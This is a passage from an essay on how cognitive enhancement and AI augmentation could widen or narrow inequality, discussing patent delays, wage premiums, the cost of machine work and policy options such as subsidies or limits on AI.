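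People who couldn't afford the latest technology would have to wait for its patents to expire. If that took 20 years and the technology improved by 3% a year, the best version would be 1.8 times as good as the one in the public domain. At 10% a year, it would be 6.7 times as good, so faster progress would widen the gap even though both versions kept improving.

Gordon and Seth's *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* warns that enhanced people could earn more and buy further enhancements, widening a "cognitive divide". The first buyers could be too far ahead for others to catch up, even if prices later fell as they did for mobile phones. Korinek and Stiglitz compare enhancement to healthcare, which some countries treat as a right and others provide mostly to those who can pay.

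The evidence from existing methods is mixed. *Augmented Human Capital* (2026) found that the wage premium associated with AI augmentation was 19 times as large at the 90th percentile of wages as at the 10th. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that giving everyone the same tool would help high earners most. Stimulants seem to do more for people who start out below average, which would narrow the gap if everyone had access to them.

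Cheaper machines would reduce the difference in pay between augmented and unaugmented workers. In the table above, the gap falls from $120 an hour to less than $4 within five years, although the augmented worker can still earn three times as much. By then, people's income would probably depend more on what they own than on whether they are augmented.

Augmented people would also have more in common with everyone else than an AI would. They would grow old, have unaugmented relatives and get one vote each. A government could narrow the gap between augmented and unaugmented people by paying for everyone's augmentation. That would do little about the gap between people and machines, which would call for shared ownership, taxes or limits on AI. Augmented people would be harder to restrain in one respect, though, because nobody could lawfully switch them off the way a company can switch off an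 AI system it controls.

Limits on AI would make inequality between people matter more. If a halt to AI development stopped machine work from getting cheaper, an augmented worker's higher pay could last as long as the halt. It would also matter a great deal who chose the small group of augmented researchers that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, and whether anyone else could overrule them.
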